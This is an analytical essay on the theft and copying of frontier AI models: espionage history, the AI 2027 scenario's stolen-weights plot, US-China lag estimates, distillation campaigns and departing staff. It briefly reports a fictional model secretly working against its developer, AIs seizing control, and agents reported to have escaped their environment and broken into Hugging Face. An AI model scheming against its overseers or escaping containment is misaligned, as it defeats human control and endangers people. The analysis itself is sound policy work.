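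East Germany used espionage in its attempt to build a one-megabit memory chip. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, a state-owned optics company, formally asked the Stasi for documents and samples. Informants delivered manufacturing information and a chip within two years. But in a *Science* news story reproduced by OODA Loop, the historian Kristie Macrakis calls the country's computing effort a fiasco. She says the effort needed far more spying and embargoed equipment than earlier projects, and that easy access to secrets had discouraged investment in research. In the same story, Meyersson describes espionage as "a way to keep up" but not a way to become a world leader.

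East Germany was an unusual thief, with a planned economy and little access to Western trade. A modern Chinese AI company can read published research, hire internationally and buy many components legally, so stolen secrets may add less to what it already knows. But it also has much better engineers and far more money than an East German state enterprise, so it can use what it steals better.

### Commercial theft since 2000

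More recent commercial cases offer weaker evidence about what the thieves gained. *America's Endangered AI* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, describes two. In 2004, Chinese hackers broke into Nortel Networks, then Canada's largest technology company, and took patents and know-how. Nortel went bankrupt in 2009, and the Chinese company Huawei moved into the market it left. This sequence does not show that the theft caused the bankruptcy, and nobody has estimated how Nortel would have done without the break-in or how much Huawei gained from it.

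The second case has a clearer link between theft and gain. In 2011, the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel stole wind turbine control software from the US company American Superconductor, which lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and stock value and cut hundreds of jobs. Sinovel later sold turbines in the United States that contained the stolen software. It already made turbines, so it did not have to build an industry around the software, which worked as copied. This makes the case a better parallel for stolen model weights than the atomic bomb is, although turbine control software goes out of date more slowly than an AI model.

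The same article cites a catalogue by researchers at Harvard and the University of California, Berkeley, of more than 300 severe cases of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft from 1995 to 2024. The article says the United States failed to protect its technology in every case. But a catalogue of thefts leaves out failed attempts, so it cannot show how often an attack on a well-defended company succeeds.

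The catalogue also includes only discovered thefts. The most skilful operations are the least likely to appear, so the true number is probably higher, and thieves may be more competent than the known cases suggest. A rise in recorded cases could come from more spying or from better detection. The Stasi records do not have this problem, because the Stasi kept them itself. Glitz and Meyersson note that West Germany exposed very few of the informants engaged in industrial espionage, so a list based on West German court cases would have missed most of what East Germany took.

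### From blueprints to weights

Thieves would also need inputs and skill to use stolen AI technology, with chips in place of uranium. Chinese developers have strong engineers and are close to the frontier, so they resemble East Germany's best industries more than its worst. The history suggests they would make good use of stolen methods.

Some knowledge is difficult to steal in any form. Assadi cites research taste, an experienced researcher's sense of which problems are worth pursuing, because it is hard to write down. Assadi also argues that stolen ideas matter less if AI progress comes mainly from making existing kinds of models larger.

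For weights, this argument supports the opposite conclusion, because the more a model's quality depends on expensive training, the more a thief saves by taking the result. The Soviet Union stole a bomb design but still had to produce its own plutonium, which took most of the effort. Stealing weights is more like stealing a finished bomb, because the training is already done. The thief can also copy the weights and run as many copies as its chips allow.

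The delay between theft and use should therefore be much shorter for model weights. Soviet scientists had the American design by about the end of the war and needed four more years to detonate a bomb. A large AI company that stole weights would already have chips and software for running similar models. It could also check a stolen model more easily, by giving it questions with known answers. Kurchatov had to hide the source of his information from most of his own scientists, who had to repeat measurements in case the documents were false. Stolen training methods are closer to the atomic case, because the thief still has to test them on its own chips.

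The Soviet copy of a 1945 American bomb was still a formidable weapon in 1949, but stolen model weights become outdated quickly. A state that relied on theft would therefore have to keep stealing, as the Stasi did. If it also let its own research shrink, as East Germany seems to have done, it would fall behind quickly once the leader's security improved.

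## The stolen model in the AI 2027 scenario

History offers no close parallel to the theft of a model that speeds up AI research, because technologies such as bombs and turbines don't help to design their successors. *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, gives the fullest published account of such a theft. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors released it through the AI Futures Project in April 2025. It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. China steals OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. In the autumn, the story splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain races on and one in which it slows down.

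### Before the theft

In early 2026, OpenBrain has about 3,000 employees and SL2 security, enough to stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. With its model Agent-1, the company does research on algorithms 50 percent faster than it would without AI. Executives realise that if China stole Agent-1, Chinese research would speed up by nearly as much. According to footnotes in the PDF edition of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, about 5 percent of the staff work on security, but they mostly cannot introduce measures that would slow research.

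By mid-2026, OpenBrain has reached SL3. DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute. The Chinese government starts to merge its companies' research into one project. Its intelligence agencies think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They can steal Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk no longer being able to get in.

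In AI 2027, Chinese spies wait to steal a more advanced model instead of taking an early one. A real state that expected only one chance might do the same, so the lack of a confirmed theft so far is weak evidence that companies are well protected.

In January 2027, OpenBrain is training Agent-2, which triples the pace of algorithmic research. OpenBrain does not release the model, and only about 250 staff and officials are supposed to know what it can do, though several spies are in the project. In February, Chinese intelligence copies the weights with help from inside the company, and OpenBrain notices too late to prevent it. Russia also tries but fails because it began infiltrating the company too late.

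The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little damage, because China has already moved 40 percent of its AI compute to an isolated and heavily guarded site. DeepCent has a mix of chips that are hard to run together, but Agent-2 is good at fixing that kind of problem. Within about a month, DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the American companies use theirs.

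### A lead of two months

The security levels in the story come from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement by one of the co-authors. Dean split RAND's scale into one for weights and one for secrets. A company reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from taking a frontier model within two months. It reaches a level for secrets if the attacker would get no more than one kilobyte of the ten most valuable kilobytes of the past month's findings, an amount an employee could memorise.

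| Date | OpenBrain's security: weights / secrets | OpenBrain staff leaking to China | Speed-up of algorithmic research: OpenBrain / DeepCent |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | SL3 / SL2 | 20 of 2,000 | 2 / 1.5 |
| April 2027 | SL3 / SL3 | 3 of 300 | 5 / 4 |
| August 2027 | SL4 / SL3 | 1 of 200 | 25 / 10 |
| December 2027 (race ending) | SL5 / SL5 | 0 of 100 | 1,000 / 200 |

The staff figures count only people with access to the most valuable secrets. The theft brings DeepCent's speed-up close to OpenBrain's by April, but the gap then widens again. In August DeepCent is two months behind and working at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. China has 10 percent of the world's AI compute, nearly all of it used by DeepCent, while OpenBrain has 20 percent and American companies together have 70 percent.

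If China had still been six months behind in August, its best model would have matched the February version of Agent-2, with a threefold speed-up instead of a tenfold one. Stolen secrets and DeepCent's own work explain part of the difference, but DeepCent did much of that work with the stolen model.

OpenBrain's algorithmic research runs at 10 times its normal speed in June and 25 times in August, so its two-month lead equals roughly 20 to 50 months of research without AI. Its six-month lead in mid-2026 equals only about nine months. By this measure, OpenBrain is further ahead after the theft than before it. This larger lead does not help people who need time to check the models, because they still work at human speed. They need several days to check what Agent-3, the next model, does in one.

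### The vote to slow down

In September 2027 OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company. The team wants to shelve it and go back to Agent-3. Managers are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. The decision goes to a committee of company leaders and government officials.

If OpenBrain stopped completely, DeepCent, working at half OpenBrain's previous pace, would need four months to close the two-month lead. It would have needed a year if the lead had still been six months. The theft therefore removes most of the time the committee could have spent on safety.

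In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. By November DeepCent has slipped to three months behind, and China offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning. Both the short lead in October and the growing lead in November serve as reasons not to slow down, so these people seem unlikely to have paused even if nobody had stolen Agent-2. The AIs eventually take control and kill almost everyone in 2030.

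In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, under public pressure and out of fear of Agent-4. The lead is two months in both endings, and two members changing their votes is enough to change the result. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains a more transparent model, Safer-1, which speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. The AI Futures Project has the two sides level by December 2027. This takes less than the four months given above because OpenBrain's capabilities have fallen instead of staying the same.

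The American side then recovers by concentrating its compute in one company. The President uses emergency powers to make the five trailing American companies sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's share. By February 2028, OpenBrain's research runs at 200 times normal speed and DeepCent's at 150 times. American cyberattacks are also slowing the Chinese project by 40 percent.

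This recovery also depends on quick success in safety research. OpenBrain has a transparent and trustworthy model by January, about three months after the vote. If that work had taken a year, the company would have spent most of it level with DeepCent or behind. Even in this ending, some researchers beg for more time to check a later model in April 2028, and OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close.

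### Where the numbers come from

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the story one period at a time, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers. However, the exercise that the AI Futures Project describes begins in April 2027 with the weights already stolen, because the group doubts that any company's security will soon be good enough to stop China. Players can therefore explore how people might react to a theft, but the exercise doesn't test how likely the theft is.

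Dean based his prediction of the theft on trends, his own judgement and two small polls at security workshops. In the first poll, in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030, and two disagreed. People who attend AI security workshops probably worry about theft more than most, and respondents were not asked about early 2027. The second poll, in January 2025, had ten participants.

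| Question in the second poll | Participants' estimate | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Would the US government learn of a 2027 weight theft within a month? | 47% | It does |
| Would a computing cluster as big as Stargate, a planned American project, reach SL5 before 2028? | 42% | OpenBrain reaches SL5 for weights at the end of 2027 |
| Would 200 top researchers on an American government project include at least one spy or coerced person? | 51% | One remains until August 2027 |

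The participants thought the first two events were slightly less likely than not. Dean raised both estimates because AI advances quickly in the story and the government gets involved early. Both changes help the defender, and OpenBrain reaches SL5 more than a year ahead of RAND's estimate. Most of the doubtful assumptions after February 2027 favour America, which counts against the suspicion that AI 2027 exaggerates China's chances.

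The scenario is a useful test of whether a theft, a race and a refusal to slow down fit together, and readers can change one assumption and follow the results. The outcome depends mostly on how much AI speeds up AI research. If the speed-up had stayed at twofold, the stolen model would have given DeepCent a one-time gain and then gone out of date. The scenario cannot show how likely the whole chain of events is, and each added detail makes the chain less likely. If each of five steps had an 80 percent chance, given the ones before, all five would happen only about a third of the time. AI 2027 describes its scenario as one of many possible futures and says the advances of 2027 could plausibly come up to five times slower or faster.

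### Objections to the theft

Some readers thought AI 2027 made theft too hard. One called it naive to suppose that China would get the weights only once or twice, especially when a rival can also learn from a model's outputs. One author agreed that China could very plausibly have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4 too, and said the choice had been a toss-up. He said the scenario stopped at one theft because OpenBrain and the government could quickly make a second slower and more expensive, and because China, already only two or three months behind, had less to gain from it.

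The first reason depends partly on file size. Agent-3 is about ten terabytes, and OpenBrain closes enough of its fast connections that copying it would take more than three months. A reviewer who commented on a draft later lost some confidence in this defence, because developers were getting more of their progress from training that also works on smaller models, and because a thief might compress the model. He guessed that China would probably have stolen a second model. OpenBrain's lead might then have shrunk to little more than the month that DeepCent needed to put Agent-2 to work.

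SL3 is not meant to stop a leading intelligence agency, so it is unsurprising that China's first theft succeeds once it makes a serious attempt. The February 2027 date is harder to defend, because Dean gives no probability that an attempt then would work. A failure would have left China with weaker models just as AI began to speed up research.

AI 2027 also treats the effect of sabotage as uncertain. It assumes that the two sides' cyberattacks roughly cancel out. If attack turned out to be much easier than defence, both projects could slow down a lot, and the ability to disrupt the other side would matter more than a few months of lead.

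The theft may also matter less to the politics than the story suggests. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander's summary, China steals the weights and stays nearly level, and an arms race follows. But American officials already argue that rivalry with China rules out a pause, though no theft has been confirmed. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). When an interviewer asked him about pausing, he said he did not know, because China might not pause either. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted the US Treasury making the same argument: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause".

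But the same article reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company can therefore stop some work while its rivals continue, at least after a serious incident of its own.

### Revisions since publication

The scenario sets the theft in February 2027, so events up to December 2026 can test only the build-up to it. The authors have conceded that AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than they had thought. In a later assessment, the AI Futures Project estimated that the speed-up in late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025.

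The AI 2027 authors moved their expected dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026, according to the *AI 2027 Update* (2026) by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original timelines. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly further. In the scenario, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027. If the real equivalent comes a year or more later, companies will have more time to improve their security, but China will also have more time to build its own chips.

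The scenario's assumption of one dominant American company has held up less well. One author has said that the race was closer than he had realised, though he still thought a single company could be a couple of months ahead within a few years. A follow-up story, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), gives OpenBrain two American competitors, each only one month behind. That would make theft easier, because a thief could target whichever of the three had the weakest security and still get a model at most a month behind OpenBrain's. Slowing down would also be harder, since OpenBrain would have to worry about its American rivals as well as DeepCent.

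Neither ending was a recommendation. The group supports *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan published in July 2026 that relies on mutual inspection instead of a lead. Rodriguez and Cox write that its deal between the United States and China would delay superintelligence until 2040. A stolen model would do less harm to such a deal than to a plan that needs a lead, but it would still help a government that meant to break the deal.

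## How large the American lead is, and how copying through public access erodes it

In *AI 2027*, the Chinese company is about six months behind in mid-2026, before it steals anything. Most estimates of the real lead at that date put the best public Chinese models four to eight months behind the best public American ones. These estimates cover only models that outsiders can test, and years of copying may already have narrowed the gap they measure.

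### Turning test scores into months

Evaluators measure a lead by giving many models the same tests, combining each model's results into one score, and looking up when the leader first reached the follower's score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023 the top model on the index has always been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

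The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimates models' ability with a method borrowed from school examinations. It assumes that each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

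CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) scored the Chinese model at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. With that gap, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

DeepSeek's own results suggested the model was only two months behind, a smaller gap than CAISI found, because of the choice of tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 74 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44 and 78 percent. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and its questions can leak into training data. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so its figure is more trustworthy than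 DeepSeek's.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, matched an American model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 on hacking tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV. Anthropic, which wants a much longer American lead, put the current lead at "at least several months" in May, and Brookings, an American think tank, says several months or more.

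| Estimate | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American frontier | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American frontier | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Leading Chinese open-weight and closed frontier | 4 to 7 months |

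### Why the estimates differ

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is much harder to interpret. In April, The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported a difference of 2.7 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a "record-low" 6 percent for June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3 percent, also described as the lowest on record. These figures come from different tests, so they do not form a trend.

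A lead measured in percentages also shrinks when the tests become too easy. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on one set of school mathematics problems, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 99.5 percent. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80 percent. An average over many easy tests would make the two models look nearly equal.

The lead is hard to measure in months because scores jump with each new release, and a follower's score usually falls between those of two of the leader's models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 points out that matching the follower to the higher-scoring of the two makes the lag too short, and matching it to the lower-scoring one makes it too long. Scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's models, which avoids this problem but makes the estimate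 depend on how the line is fitted.

Converting a gap in points into months also depends on the speed of progress. Since September 2024, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. At that rate, the average eight-point gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026 would take about seven months to close, but Epoch AI's comparison gives four months. That three-month discrepancy is large relative to a total lead of six months.

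### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and many commentators concluded that the American lead was over. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 until early 2027. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described developers as dazzled. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". He wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

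The test results were more mixed than these reactions suggest. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found Kimi K3 comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but behind the two newest American models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 beat both of the newest models in a ranking of website code based on human preference. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, Kimi K3 solved about 39 percent, while some American models solved close to 90 percent.

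The gap was wider in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well below the best American models, although Fortune had called it "Mythos-level". The two institutes tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's own choosing on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the best models did it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The tests were few, and the institutes called them preliminary, but the difference between 0 and 20 flaws is too large to be chance.

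Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158 on Epoch AI's index and Fable 5 scored 163, a gap of about four months at the recent rate of progress. In *On Kimi K3*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz put the lag at no less than four months and guessed six. He thought Moonshot was closer to the frontier in post-training, which teaches a model to answer well and carry out tasks, than in pre-training, the long first stage that uses most of the data.

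The estimate of a couple of weeks is hard to reconcile with these results. It seems to depend on treating Kimi K3 as nearly equal to Fable 5, which Anthropic had released about a month earlier. That comparison is defensible for writing website code but not for mathematics or hacking. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

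### Models that outsiders cannot test

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and the public could not use a comparable model until Fable 5 came out in June. During those two months, anyone comparing public models would have underestimated the American lead.

The correction is simple if both sides' delays are known. Call the gap between public models g, the time an American company keeps a finished model to itself u, and the same delay for the Chinese company c. Then:

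real gap = g + u − c

If g is six months, u is three and c is one, the real gap is eight months. The value of g comes from measurements, but the delays u and c are invented. Both delays could change quickly, since a company will hold back its best model for longer if it worries about misuse or wants the model for its own research.

Chinese delays may also be growing. Anthropic thinks Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models proprietary, so comparisons that use only open-weight models may overstate the American lead. Amodei wrote in July that the most dangerous model might be one that an authoritarian government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Such a project would make the Chinese delay, c, large and the real American lead smaller than the public one.

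### How distillation works

To distil a rival's model, a company sends it many prompts, such as programming tasks or legal questions, and saves the answers. The company can then discard the bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works, and train its own model to produce the good ones. Answers that include the rival model's reasoning are especially useful, because the company's model can learn the intermediate steps as well as the result.

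Anthropic has published the most detailed counts of this activity. A 2026 report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, titled *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, adds them up to at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes more than 28.8 million to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. These are allegations from a competitor, they cover different periods, and no outsider has the data to check them.

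Distillation works best for skills that are visible in the answers and that the student model can almost perform, such as formatting, step-by-step working, tool use and common kinds of programming. It is less useful for abilities that depend on very broad knowledge or long practice on hard problems. Kimi K3's results fit this pattern, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain its weakness in hacking. American companies also block many hacking requests, so a rival probably cannot collect many good examples. The pattern is suggestive but not proof, because a company with too few chips for practice on hard problems would show the same weaknesses without copying anyone.

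Distillation saves compute but still needs a lot of it. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens (an invented figure), 44.8 million exchanges would supply about 90 billion tokens, while developers pre-train large models on trillions. The student's owner still has to pay for pre-training, for training on the copied answers, and for running the finished model. According to UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, a summary of a newspaper report, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights, and Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked compute.

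Amodei therefore treats distillation as a partial way around chip controls. He thinks it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the frontier but cannot make them match or surpass it. Anthropic adds that distillation needs some minimum amount of compute to work well, so stricter chip controls would also make it less effective.

### The September 2026 advisory

The strongest official accusation so far came in September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have taken "billions of tokens" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese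 government is probably aware of it.

The companies allegedly reached the models through the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers, and resellers that hide who the customer is. They also used grey-market relay services, known as transfer stations, to get around bans on users in China, and bought subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. They spread requests over several routes so that no single provider would see the whole campaign. The agencies advise American companies to watch for these patterns, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

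The advisory's most important claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale measures how much effort a company put into copying, not how much the copying improved its model, which might have been almost as good without it. In Anthropic's counts, Alibaba made more than eight times as many exchanges as Moonshot, yet Moonshot's model was the one that alarmed Washington in July.

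Some of the advisory's dates are also doubtful. The advisory says that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The models it names include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. DeepSeek had released the original R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have had later versions of V3 in mind, but then the period they give is wrong.

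The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Since Fable 5 became available only in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July, that data could have affected only the last few weeks of training. It might still have improved the model noticeably, but Moonshot must have built most of Kimi K3 before Fable 5 was public.

### What Chinese companies did themselves

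Much of the Chinese reply concerns whether distillation is wrong. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted industry technique that American laboratories have begun to call theft. SCSP agrees that the technique is standard but objects to the fake accounts and the evasion of access rules. Alibaba, one of the accused companies, has denied a separate allegation about chip supply.

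Researchers also credit Chinese companies with real engineering. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a method Moonshot published that used 20 percent less training compute. With that saving, a company can do a quarter more training on the same chips. SCSP, which favours strong action against distillation, acknowledges such gains and warns that benchmark scores cannot separate them from the effects of copying.

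Epoch AI's estimates of training compute show how hard it is to separate the effect of copying from other causes. DeepSeek's R1 model of May 2025 used roughly an eighth of the compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months older, and scored about the same. Copied answers could explain this, but so could more efficient methods or the large body of public research. Mowshowitz's description of Kimi K3 as "somewhat distilled" is about as precise as the public evidence allows.

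How much a follower relies on copying matters for any plan to pause, because in Gan's model a follower that relies on it slows down soon after the leader stops.

### What a thief could still gain

A lead of four to eight months is already too short for most plans that depend on one. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months. Even in the optimistic ending of *AI 2027*, the lead runs out before the safety work is finished.

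With a lead this short, the gain from a theft depends mostly on which model the thief takes. In the invented example above, the public gap is six months, the American delay is three and the Chinese delay is one. If a thief needs one month to get a stolen model running, stealing the newest public model leaves it four months behind instead of eight, while stealing the newest unreleased model leaves it only one month behind. The second theft gains seven months, nearly twice as much as the first, and distillation could not achieve the same result.

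Some analysts would therefore treat theft as a secondary problem. Fedasiuk argues that the rivalry is becoming a competition over infrastructure, and that export controls slow China's expansion by limiting its computing power. On this view, a country that can already build or download a nearly equal model gains more from another data centre than from stolen weights. This is probably right for ordinary commercial uses.

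This argument is less convincing for hacking, where the gap is much larger than the average. A government that stole one of the best American models in July 2026 would have gained a skill that Kimi K3 did not show at all in the browser tests. A lead of a few months also represents more progress than it used to. The frontier gains 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with six a year for models without step-by-step reasoning, so a six-month lead now amounts to about seven points instead of three.

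Limiting copying would make theft more valuable. Suppose chip controls and blocked accounts widened the public gap from six months to 18, with the same delays as before. Stealing the newest unreleased model would then gain China 19 months instead of seven. The Chinese government would have fewer other ways to catch up, so it would have more reason to spend heavily on breaking in.

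## Ideas that leave with people

The people who build a model remember how they did it, and they can resign, found companies, move abroad or talk to friends. Most of this is legal, and neither blocking fake accounts nor restricting chip exports prevents it. It speeds up a rival's research just as stolen secrets would, so a plan that depends on a long lead has to account for it even if nobody breaks in.

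### What people take with them

A person can copy explicit secrets, such as source code, a chip design or a table of training settings. Know-how is harder to write down. For example, an experienced engineer may recognise from the shape of a graph that a training run is about to fail. People can also tell a rival simply that an approach works, which may take only one sentence but can save the rival months of work on approaches that don't.

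| What leaves | Usual route | What American law can do |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit secrets | A copied file | Criminal charges, damages, orders to return or delete the material |
| Know-how | A new job | Very little in California |
| Knowledge that an approach works | Conversation, a paper, a product launch | Almost nothing once a product has revealed it |

Employees who leave a lab to found another can take a great deal of know-how with them at once. Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. It launched its first Claude model in March 2023, on the same day OpenAI released GPT-4.

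Ideas used to spread between AI companies mainly through published papers. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Companies now publish less. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method, and the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers for six months. Publishing less keeps methods secret for longer, but gives rivals more reason to hire the people who know them.

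Ideas can also leave through contractors. Companies that supply training data written by human experts often serve several AI developers, and the instructions they receive can reveal which skills each developer is working on. When Meta bought 49 percent of one such supplier, Scale AI, in June 2025, Google and OpenAI moved to cut back their work with it. In September, Scale sued its competitor Mercor, alleging that a former Scale employee had taken more than 100 confidential documents about its customers.

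### Job-hopping and California law

The *State of Talent Report* (2025) from the venture capital firm SignalFire found that 80 percent of Anthropic's staff were still there two years after joining, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. These figures predate the summer of 2025, when Meta recruited a group of OpenAI researchers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

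In January 2026, two co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI staff had started the year before, went back to OpenAI. OpenAI says that 400 people have joined it from Apple, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026).

Even a company with good retention cannot keep a widely known method to itself for long. Suppose that people leave independently and at a steady rate, and that 80 percent stay for two years. The chance that at least one person who knows a method leaves within six months is 43 percent if ten people know it and 94 percent if 50 do. At OpenAI's two-year retention rate of 67 percent, the figures are 63 and 99 percent. The chance of a leak is lower than these figures because not everyone who leaves joins a rival or talks about past work.

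Most leading American AI companies are in California, where employers have few ways to stop people from taking ideas to a rival. A non-compete clause bars someone from working for a competitor after leaving a job, and California has treated nearly all such clauses as void since 1872. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that this helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology cluster around Boston, where employers could enforce non-competes. Californian firms lost secrets when engineers left, but they gained from the engineers they hired.

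Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer tested part of this argument in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006). They used monthly survey data on college-educated men and found that those in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers about 40 percent more often than the sample average. Computer workers elsewhere in California moved about as often, which suggests that state law plays some part. But outside computing, Californians moved no more often than other Americans, so the law cannot be the whole explanation. The data recorded only job changes, so they don't measure how much knowledge moved with each person.

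Losing any employee to a local rival hurts a plan that depends on one careful company staying ahead. But a plan that only needs democracies to stay ahead can tolerate movement between American companies, and may even benefit from it, provided ideas spread more slowly to China.

### Linwei Ding

The best-documented criminal case about AI secrets involved data-centre technology, not model weights. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The material described the design of Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a network card that connects them. The indictment alleged that he pasted the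 material into a notes application on his work laptop and saved it as PDF files, which helped him avoid detection.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told potential investors that he could adapt Google's designs to build an AI supercomputer. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, 19 months after the uploads began, and resigned less than two weeks later.

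On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The jurors deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

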